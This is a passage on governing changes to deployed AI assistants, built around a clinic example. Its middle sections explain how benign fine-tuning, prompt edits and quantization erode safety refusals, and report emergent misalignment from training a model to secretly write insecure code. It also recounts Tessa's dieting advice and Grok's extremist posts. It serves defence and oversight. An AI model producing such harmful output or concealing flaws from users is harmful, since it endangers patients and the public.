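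These participants did better with control even though nobody had explained to them how the model worked, which contradicts the simplest version of Barbosa and Barbosa's warning. But the conditions were favorable, since participants changed one forecast at a time, knew the model's average error, and risked a few dollars at most. Dietvorst and colleagues add that tight limits may reduce accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

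*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explaining the model first, as Barbosa and Barbosa propose, had little effect. In the experiment, 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and about half of them saw graphs of how each factor moved the model's forecast. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of the people who saw the graphs chose it, against 60.2% of the others. Letting people change the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising use from 51.1% to 73.9% and cutting the average error from 128 bicycles to 110.

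People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors (109 against 116), but the difference could be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect an effect this small. They also didn't check whether anyone had studied the graphs. Their result is evidence against relying on showing people a model's logic once, but we can learn little from it about people who really understand the model.

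There is less evidence on control over the model itself. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), letting forecasters choose the model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts later. Forecasters don't always find the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. This is mildly encouraging, but forecasters soon learn how many units the company sold, while the receptionist never finds out about most of the messages her slider affects.

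### Satisfaction with a poor model

Easy correction can also make a bad model harder to detect from user satisfaction. In *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019) had 750 people do a game-like task, varying the automation's accuracy and how easily and how far people could correct its results by hand. When correcting was easy, people reported the same satisfaction even if the automation was very inaccurate.

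An undo button is worth offering because it can keep users satisfied when a model makes mistakes, but this also makes satisfaction surveys a poor way to detect those mistakes. If a supplier's update doubled the number of wrong bookings made by a clinic's assistant, a receptionist who could fix each one with a click might be as content as before. The clinic would have to count her corrections to notice the change.

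### Settings that do nothing

A setting can make people more satisfied even when it doesn't work. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that was supposed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity but actually shuffled the posts. People with the slider were about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people without one. They also easily found explanations for posts that didn't fit the setting.

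Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested that effect again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), and it nearly vanished. This time 762 American adults browsed a feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Only 28% of the people with the placebo slider touched it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control (an estimated 12%, against 8%), but they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

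Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original placebo slider may have been useful, because the first feed showed ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones. The second feed scrolled endlessly, so people could find new posts without the slider. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a separate series of 17 experiments with 10,825 people, also suggests that people are harder to fool than psychologists had assumed. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a better outcome unless it really improved their chances.

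These results should discourage anyone who hopes to calm users with a fake slider. They are also a problem for designers of real ones. The working slider didn't make people noticeably happier than the placebo, so its designer couldn't have told from user ratings whether it was connected. In follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider felt more in control even if they didn't use it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more.

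All these sliders changed the feed immediately. Hsu and colleagues didn't test buttons meant to show users fewer posts of some kind, which may take days to change the feed or may never visibly change it.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) describes a test of such buttons by the foundation behind the Firefox browser. It collected data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. Between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022), the researchers analysed more than half a billion recommendations that YouTube made after people had used its negative feedback tools. The work included a randomised controlled test, as the Washington Examiner reported in *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. Mozilla gives these results for the four buttons:

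| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube still recommended 57 of every 100 unwanted videos after users pressed the most effective button, which blocks a channel, and 89 after they pressed "Not interested", although that label states the user's wish most plainly. The channel button probably works better partly because it names a specific thing to block, while a lack of interest is hard to interpret. After one volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, YouTube recommended one about what a dad had eaten.

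Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, and 39.3% of them felt the controls had no impact on their recommendations, according to its announcement. The controls did have an effect, though for two of the buttons it was small. Many participants described trial and error with limited success, which is roughly what Barbosa and Barbosa would predict.

YouTube objected that the report ignores how its systems work, although the users pressing the buttons didn't know how they worked either. The objection is partly fair, because someone who dislikes one badly made cooking video may still want good ones, and a researcher has to decide which later videos count as unwanted.

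### A TikTok audit with copied accounts

A user who presses "Not interested" can't see the feed she would have had otherwise. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this problem for TikTok by copying accounts. They recorded what an automated account had watched and sent the same history to TikTok's servers from new accounts. Several accounts could then start from one history and behave differently. In one test, the shared history showed an interest in cooking, and each account went through another 200 videos:

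| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of its feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the cooking videos by 47.5%. Pressing the button cut them by 84.4%, to a level that Kaplan and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically from that of an account with no history. This took about ten presses per account (4.75% of 200). TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many people may never find it.

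The researchers then did 15 more runs, with videos on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten runs and about equally well in the other five. Afterwards, some accounts began watching the topic again while their copies kept rejecting it. Those that had only skipped got significantly more of the topic than their copies in 11 of 15 runs. This happened with fewer of the accounts that had used the button.

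Whether it is a fault for rejected content to return depends on the user. Someone who gets over a dislike of cooking videos will be glad to see them again, but someone trying to stop gambling could undo weeks of effort in one bad evening. Since one button can't serve both people, a designer could offer "less of this for now" and "never show me this" as separate choices. The second should stay in effect even if the user later watches a few minutes of that content.

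Kaplan's automated accounts on TikTok rejected every video they recognised on one topic and did little else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers on YouTube had ordinary, mixed habits. The 84.4% on TikTok is therefore closer to what a very persistent user could achieve, and comparing it with the 11% on YouTube doesn't show that TikTok's button is nearly eight times better.

People also steer these feeds without meaning to. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) trained a program to push TikTok's recommendations towards chosen topics and moods through actions such as liking videos. Someone who likes a friend's sad video to comfort them is using the same control.

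### Three separate measurements

A setting can make users feel in control, change the output, or improve the result. It can do any of these without the others, so a designer has to measure each one.

| Study | What users felt | What the control did to the output | Whether the result was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | More satisfied if they could adjust | Moved forecasts by a few percentiles | Yes, because more people used the model |
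| Hsu and colleagues, placebo slider | Slightly more in control, if they used it | Shuffled the posts whatever the setting | Not measured apart from satisfaction |
| Mozilla | 39.3% felt no impact | Prevented 11% to 43% of unwanted videos | Not measured |
| Kaplan and colleagues | No human users | Cut cooking videos by up to 84.4% | Not measured |

The last column is mostly empty because a feed, unlike a forecast, has no right answer. To fill it in for TikTok, researchers would have to study users for months to find out whether those who used the button slept better or gambled less.

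### Before offering a setting

If the clinic's IT firm wants to give the receptionist the handover slider, it should first run the same 1,000 stored messages through the assistant at each position. It should also run them twice at one position, because a model's replies vary by chance. If those two runs differ as much as runs at different positions do, the slider has no noticeable effect.

A slider that sets how often an assistant hands messages over to a firm's receptionist can change the number of handovers without preventing any mistakes. To estimate how many mistakes the handovers prevent, somebody has to mark which messages the assistant mishandled. The firm should display that estimate beside the slider, because otherwise the receptionist sees only the work the handovers give her and not the mistakes they prevent.

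The firm should also ask her what she thinks the slider does. Hsu and colleagues recommend asking users how a feature works and why they use it, and treat a mismatch between their answers and reality as a clear sign that something has gone wrong. She may believe, for instance, that a lower setting makes the assistant more careful, or that the change lasts only until the end of her shift. A clearer label would fix the first mistake. The second might be easier to fix by making the slider return to its normal position overnight, as she expects.

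The slider's range also needs a limit. People in the forecasting studies were nearly as willing to use a model they could adjust by 2 percentiles as one they could adjust by 10, so the clinic would probably lose little by offering only three positions, all approved by a doctor. None of them should affect the clinic's third bound, which sends any message that mentions a medicine and a quantity to a person. If the slider could be set to no handovers, a busy receptionist could switch that bound off.

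## What happens when non-specialists alter a model

The receptionist can move the slider only to positions that a doctor has approved. The practice manager can rewrite the whole system prompt in a text box. If the clinic moves to a downloadable model, its IT firm can fine-tune the model on old conversations or compress it to run on a cheaper computer. People have good reasons to make these changes, but any of them can weaken a limit that nobody meant to change.

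### How harmless training data weakens safeguards

Suppliers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call the result safety alignment. Fine-tuning a model on any subject changes the same weights that encode this alignment.

Suppose a safety loss measures how far the model's replies to harmful requests are from proper refusals. Its gradient, g_s, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and g_t does the same for the loss on the new task. As in retraining, a step on the task moves the weights by −ηg_t, where η is the step size. The safety loss then changes by about

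−η(g_s · g_t),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Take a model with only two weights, with g_s = (1, −2), g_t = (2, 3) and η = 0.1. The product is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 3 = −4, so the safety loss rises by 0.4. The training examples needn't mention anything harmful for this to happen. Lowering the second weight improves the task and damages the refusals.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that training examples whose gradients conflict with safety in this way are enough to cause the damage but aren't necessary for it. According to the paper, most researchers blame the damage on a small number of such examples.

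One reason is that g_s may be close to zero, since the supplier has already trained the model until its safety loss was low. The formula then predicts almost no change, and the actual change depends mainly on the curvature of the safety loss. For each weight, the loss rises by about half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. The step in the example moves the two weights by −0.2 and −0.3. If the curvatures are 20 and 0.1, the loss rises by ½(20 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.3²), or about 0.4 again. Nearly all of that rise comes from the first weight, although it moved less.

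In a model with billions of weights, only a few directions are this steep, and a random step would almost certainly miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning soon moves the weights in these directions, even if it starts at right angles to them, because the task's gradient changes as the weights move and can bend the path towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in the steep directions grows at least with the square of the training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the training time multiplies the minimum damage by 16.

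This result covers only early training, and it assumes that the task's path bends that way. Springer and colleagues couldn't check the bending directly because the calculation takes too much computation. Instead, they scored how far fine-tuning had moved two small models in the steep directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated dangerous training sets from benign ones. It didn't clearly separate them when they used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. A small IT firm would most likely use LoRA. Calculating the score also requires the finished weight changes, so the firm could use it as a warning before deployment but not before training.

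Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the model Qwen3-8B while they fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers. At first the weights moved quickly in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. The late drop fits the theory of Springer and colleagues, but the slowing doesn't, since they expect the drift to speed up, at least early on. Either way, a good safety score halfway through training is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

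Refusals are also fragile because they depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" will almost certainly continue as a refusal, while one that begins "Two tablets" will probably continue as advice. A small shift in the probabilities of the opening words can replace a refusal with an answer. Replies in old help-desk conversations rarely begin with a refusal, so training on them may cause such a shift even if every conversation is harmless.

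### How much damage the experiments found

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, drew wide attention to the way fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They sent it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave the worst grade to 31.8% of the replies, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning, when the model also had a different system prompt. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage, which a non-specialist choosing those settings would have no reason to expect.

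GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but later experiments on open models found similar losses. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did the safety training of an older Llama model themselves, so that they knew exactly what the training contained. The share of harmful replies rose from 3.3% to 32.3% after further training on Alpaca, and to 29.7% after further training on summaries of chat messages.

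The best counterevidence comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*. They fine-tuned three newer small models on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the models' behaviour changed little.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | Replies with the worst grade | 1.8% (other system prompt) | 31.8% |
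| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | Harmful replies | 3.3% | 32.3% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Dolly | Safety score (higher is safer) | about 5.0 | below 1.0 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca, cleaned | Harm grade from 1 to 5 | 1.01 | 1.13 |

The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since Hsiung and colleagues used 52,000 Alpaca examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues offer another explanation. In their experiments, safeguards weakened substantially when training taught a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused. The model could then become less inclined to refuse any request, including harmful ones. A standard filter for harmful content found nothing wrong with that training data.

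A clinic could easily create such a training set by accident. Suppose patients complain that the assistant won't say which doctor handles diabetes when their question mentions metformin. The manager collects 300 of these needless refusals, writes the answer the assistant should have given in each case, and asks the IT firm to train the model on them. Every example is correct and harmless, but together they teach the model to stop refusing when a patient mentions a medicine.

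### Safety scores that shift

Most of these figures come from a single training run, and a second run can produce different results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. Then they counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled.

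Harm rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. If the IT firm had added a protection to only the first run, it might have credited the protection with a nine-point improvement that was due to chance.

Testing the same finished model several times also gave different scores, and the scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals. When asked to write an insult about Asian students, one model scolded the user once and wrote racist abuse another time. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, increased the Llama models' average harm score but had no visible effect on Mistral.

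Fraser and colleagues therefore ask researchers to repeat their runs and report how much the results vary. Their own results show fairly clearly the direction of the effect in these models, but cast doubt on comparisons between methods that differ by a few points. Such comparisons are common in papers about protections.

When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost far less safety, so the damage seems to come from new content or style rather than from the training procedure. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, for $17.42 with Alpaca and $37.95 with Dolly, the resulting models scored as safer than the original. OpenAI's log listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that the company adds its own protections. Using a supplier's fine-tuning service may therefore be safer than fine-tuning a downloaded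 model, although outsiders can't see what the protections are.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it did so in 20% of its replies to eight selected questions and 6% of its replies to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the effect was, because nobody chose those 48 questions for their striking answers.

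When Betley and colleagues presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code itself can't be the cause. The misbehaviour apparently depended on whether the examples implied that their writer was secretly harming users or was a teacher answering a request.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern in the model's internal state that exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut the broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. This is good evidence that the effect works through this pattern in the models tested. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the explanation unsettled, because researchers have supported competing explanations with different models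 and data that can't yet be compared directly. It also distinguishes this problem from the loss of refusals. A model can start answering harmful requests without volunteering malicious advice, so a test for one problem can miss the other.

It is also unclear how common the problem is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, citing earlier work, describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both very large.

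A clinic could accidentally train its assistant on bad examples if it doesn't read all of the training data. For example, an archive of 4,000 conversations might include a year in which a former receptionist told patients to double their tablets. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, small models trained on bad medical advice became about as harmful as those trained on openly harmful material.

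### What protections achieve and cost

The simplest protection is to mix examples of proper refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset, which cut the share of worst replies from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%. Adding more than 250 made little further difference.

The results depend on the task. When Hsiung and colleagues added refusals to the chat summaries, harmful replies fell from 29.7% to 2.7% and the summaries were just as good. With Alpaca, harmful replies fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%. A stronger method, which teaches the model to associate refusing with a hidden trigger, brought them down to 3.7%. But the model then scored 5.26 for general usefulness, compared with 5.96 after unprotected fine-tuning and 6.68 before any fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tunes a model to make it more useful might not accept the lower score.

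Another approach limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, penalise departures from the original model's replies, and increase the penalty whenever a training example looks risky. They tested this on five small models with deliberately harmful training data, a harder case than an honest mistake. Ordinary fine-tuning left the models complying with about 97% of harmful requests, while the adjustable penalty kept compliance between 1% and 9%. A fixed penalty did nearly as well, at 4% to 14%. The adjustable version also needs a way to judge risk, and the more thorough of its two methods uses a second language model, which must read replies throughout training.

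Stopping training early may be the easiest way to guard against the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the task before the misbehaviour appeared. In most cases, stopping at that point avoided the misbehaviour and kept over 90% of task performance. Customers who can't inspect intermediate versions of the model can use smaller training steps, which removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of task performance.

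All these methods require someone to know the problem exists, and most require control over training. None eliminates the risk, so the firm still has to test the finished model.

### Rewriting the instructions

Most non-specialists will never fine-tune a model, but anyone who can write can edit a system prompt. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a cooking chatbot by changing its instructions. The participants worked by trial and error instead of testing systematically. They tended to keep or drop an instruction based on whether it worked in one conversation.

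Such small trials can make an instruction look better or worse than it is. An instruction that fails in one conversation out of ten will pass a three-conversation trial 73% of the time (0.9³). Three good replies are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for the clinic's drills. A person who abandons an instruction after one bad reply may be discarding one that works nine times in ten.

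The participants also drew on their experience of instructing people. They preferred to state what they wanted and were reluctant to include sample conversations, although these often work well with language models. A new receptionist told "don't talk about doses" will understand, that day and the next week, that this includes hints about doses, whereas a model may follow the same instruction in one conversation and not in the next.

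Later observations at a large company suggest that regular users have some of the same difficulties. Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, analysed records of employees editing prompts. The employees mostly made small changes to an existing prompt but sometimes made several before running it again, which makes it hard to tell which change had an effect.

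The ten participants in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* used a model from before ChatGPT, and current models follow instructions much more reliably. This may make careless testing more tempting, since the first few replies will nearly always look good. The tests by McCauley and colleagues showed that wording still matters. An editor who tests only the behaviour he wanted to change will also miss side effects like those Chang and colleagues measured.

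### Compressing a model

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits each, it takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary graphics card. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes the usual method, post-training quantization, which stores a finished model's weights in a coarser format without further training. With 4 bits, each weight can have only 16 values. If these are spaced 0.1 apart, weights of 0.137 and 0.06 both become 0.1.

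Engineers commonly check an altered model with perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Perplexity is a poor test of refusals because they make up so little of that text. Suppose a model's average loss per token is 2.0, which gives a perplexity of e², or 7.39. Compression then ruins its refusals, raising the loss on them from 0.5 to 3.0, but they account for one token in a thousand of the test text. The average loss rises to 2.0025 and the perplexity to 7.41, an increase that engineers would probably overlook.

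Researchers have found this kind of hidden damage in real models. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) credits Kharinaev and colleagues with first discovering that compression can remove safeguards while perplexity stays low. It also cites a finding that compressed models could recover up to 83% of the sensitive information that unlearning had supposedly removed. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that models compressed to 3 bits gave biased answers to 6% to 21% of the test questions they had previously answered without bias, and that standard quality measures didn't show the change.

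The effects of compression vary. According to the review of earlier work in *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression can also make a model refuse more often, and moderate compression to 4 bits sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. On this evidence, a firm might reasonably prefer 4 bits to 3, but it can't assume that 4 bits is safe for its own model. One possible reason for the variation is that whether a model refuses depends on the opening words of its reply. If "I'm sorry" and "Yes" were almost equally probable as openings, a small rounding error could change which was more probable, turning a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

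Engineers can also compress the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results while it writes. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), this can cause sudden losses of safety that differ from model to model and that perplexity doesn't detect. Because the compression is a server setting and doesn't change the weights, a hosting company that changes it to save money could truthfully tell the clinic that the model is the same as before.

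### Tessa

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had to withdraw a public chatbot after one of the chatbot's components changed. The chatbot, Tessa, was meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis developed it with other researchers, and a company called Cass operated the software.

The chatbot Tessa guided people through a programme on body image using only replies that experts had written in advance. This limited its conversation but prevented it from saying anything the experts hadn't approved. In a trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape than those who didn't.

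In May 2023, as NEDA was preparing to close its telephone helpline, an eating-disorder consultant named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell published her experience, and NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

The chatbot's scripts hadn't contained the dieting advice. NPR (2023), in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health*, reported that Cass had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI in a system upgrade the year before. Cass's chief executive said the company's contract with NEDA allowed the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it.

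Cass's new feature let Tessa answer questions that the scripts didn't cover, but it removed the guarantee that the scripts had provided, which was the same as that of the prepared sentences proposed for the clinic's assistant. Cass had technical skill, and the feature must have looked like an ordinary improvement to a software company. The trial with 700 women tested only the scripted Tessa, but the chatbot kept its name after the upgrade, so anyone who looked up the evidence would have found a successful trial of a different system.

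### The clinic manager's new prompt

Suppose the clinic's assistant has passed all the tests described so far, but patients complain that it sounds cold. The manager adds three sentences to the system prompt, telling the assistant to greet patients warmly, avoid turning anyone away, and answer questions about preparing for an appointment. He tries three messages, likes the replies, and saves the new version, all within ten minutes.

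The third sentence causes the problem. Patients coming in for a blood test often ask whether to take their morning tablets first. Because that question is about preparing for an appointment, the assistant now answers, "Just take them as usual with a little water." This breaks the second bound, which forbids it to tell patients to take or skip a medicine, and the answer is wrong for some tablets and some tests.

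The edit invalidates only some of the earlier results. The last column shows what would have happened if the IT firm had fine-tuned or compressed the model instead.

| Earlier result | After the new prompt | After fine-tuning or compression |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor found no breach in 500 conversations | No longer holds | No longer holds |
| 7,599 test conversations gave no dose advice | No longer holds | No longer holds |
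| The model puts the clinic's instructions above a patient's | Needs retesting, because wording affects it | No longer holds |
| The calendar code rejects a slot on day 91 | Holds | Holds |
| The off switch worked 300 times | Holds | Holds if the model runs on the same server |
| The reply check caught 900 of 1,000 planted doses | Holds for replies like those | Holds for replies like those |
| One blocked reply in twelve is a real breach | No longer holds | No longer holds |
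| Each slider position produces a known number of handovers | No longer holds | No longer holds |
| The rollback drill restored the old model, prompt and reply check | Holds, so the manager can undo his edit | Holds as long as the old model is in storage |

The results that still hold after the change mostly concern ordinary code outside the model, which neither the new prompt nor new weights can alter. Of these, the result for the reply check is the most likely to mislead the manager. The check works exactly as it did before, but it looks for a number near the name of a medicine, so it would miss a reply like "take them as usual", which contains neither.

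In the earlier example, the check caught nine of the ten improper replies each month. If the new prompt adds 30 improper replies a month about morning tablets, none with a number, the check still catches only nine, and 31 improper replies reach patients each month instead of one. The total number of blocked replies stays at about 109, so the log of blocked replies looks the same as the month before.

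## Deciding who may change what and checking each change

The clinic's manager could save a new prompt in ten minutes because nobody had decided who may edit it or which tests an edit must pass. Software firms guard against this with change control, a fixed procedure for altering a system in use. Someone lists what can change and decides who may change each item. Staff then sort changes by what they could affect, test the new version against the old one, release it in stages, and keep records that let them restore the old version.

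### What can change, and who may change it

The earlier table of control points covered the parts that staff use to steer the assistant. Change control has to cover more, because a change to almost any part can alter the replies. At the clinic, the parts under change control include the list of medicines, how long the software waits for the reply check, the format in which a hosting company stores the weights, and the code that joins the system prompt and the patient's message into one text.

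*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) divides changes into four layers: the model, the system around it (including its tools and system prompt), the safeguards, and the organisation. The organisational layer is easy to forget because a change there may not alter any files. For example, if the receptionist starts leaving at four instead of six, nobody will be there to respond to the handover button for two more hours a day.

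Each item needs someone who may change it and, for anything risky, a second person who has to agree:

| Change | Who may make it | Who must agree | Tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, in a form that accepts only times | Receptionist | Nobody | None |
| List of medicines | One doctor | The other doctor | Planted replies |
| System prompt | Manager | A doctor | Old and new versions compared on every bound |
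| Reply check, or the code that assembles the prompt | IT firm | Manager | The same comparison, plus the drills |
| Model version, weights or storage format | Supplier or IT firm | Manager and a doctor | Everything |
| Return to an approved earlier version | Anyone on duty | Nobody | None |

The table sorts changes by what the altered part can affect. An edit's size and purpose are poor guides to its effects, since three friendly sentences were enough to break the clinic's second bound. Opening hours belong in the first row only if the IT firm takes them out of the prompt, because otherwise whoever updates them can also change anything else in it.

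Rolling back a change needs no approval, because a delay could hurt a patient, while an unnecessary rollback only leaves the clinic without an improvement for a few days. It is harder to write rules for urgent repairs. A rule that required a week of tests would have delayed OpenAI's late-night prompt fix for GPT-4o's flattery. The clinic could let one person make an emergency edit that expires after 24 hours unless a doctor approves it.

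To avoid a surprise like Tessa's upgrade, the clinic should also have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of each new version and allow enough time to test it before withdrawing the old one.

A manager who has the password can break a written rule. To prevent this, the IT firm can remove everyone's direct access to the live prompt and have a release program install only versions that two people have approved.

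### Three changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. Three times in 2025, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on a change to its instructions.

In February, Grok began to disregard sources that linked Musk or Donald Trump to misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*. The employee apparently changed the prompt without asking anyone, and xAI reversed the change soon after users reported it.

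At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok kept turning to the subject of "white genocide". xAI said the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time there was a review process, but whoever made the change got around it, Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin noted that xAI did not disclose who that was. IT-Online quoted xAI's promises to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. The last promise implies that an employee made the change.

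Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally added outdated instructions. These led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

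xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. Musk's own account was different. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, a remark Maginative reproduced. Both could be right, since an instruction to match a post's tone does more damage in a model that has learned to write extremist posts. If so, deleting the instruction removed only part of the problem.

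xAI kept at least the first of its promises for a time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to a published record of new prompt changes on 15 July. But a published prompt gives outsiders little warning if other code can add instructions before the model reads it. It is less clear what became of the promised review. In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the signatories asked that July which checks the company had put in place since May. As for the monitoring, xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The 16 hours ended at about three in the afternoon, so at least three hours passed before the shutdown, which is slow for a team that was supposed to be on watch day and night.

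The people who changed Grok worked for the company that built it, so teaching them how language models work would not have helped. In February and May, the problem was that one person could change the live prompt without anyone else's approval. xAI doesn't describe anyone breaking a rule in July, and a second approver might well have passed an update that looked like routine code. A test would have been more likely to catch it. If the clinic's IT firm records the exact text the model receives, it can compare that text before and after each release. An outdated instruction then appears as extra lines, which the firm can find without statistics.

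### Comparing the old and new versions

Most faults don't appear as extra lines, so staff have to run both versions on test messages and count the breaches. Suppose the old version breaches a bound in 1% of test conversations and the clinic wants to notice if the new one does so in 3%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

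conversations. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, which means that one harmless change in twenty will appear to make a difference, half the time for the worse. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real rise to 3% four times out of five. The bracket comes to 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039, and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives roughly 765 conversations per version. The clinic would expect about 8 breaches from the old version and 23 from the new one.

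| Rise in breaches | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 3% | 765 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4,350 |

The last row is the clinic's own case, since the manager's edit raised the number of improper replies from 10 to 40 in 10,000.
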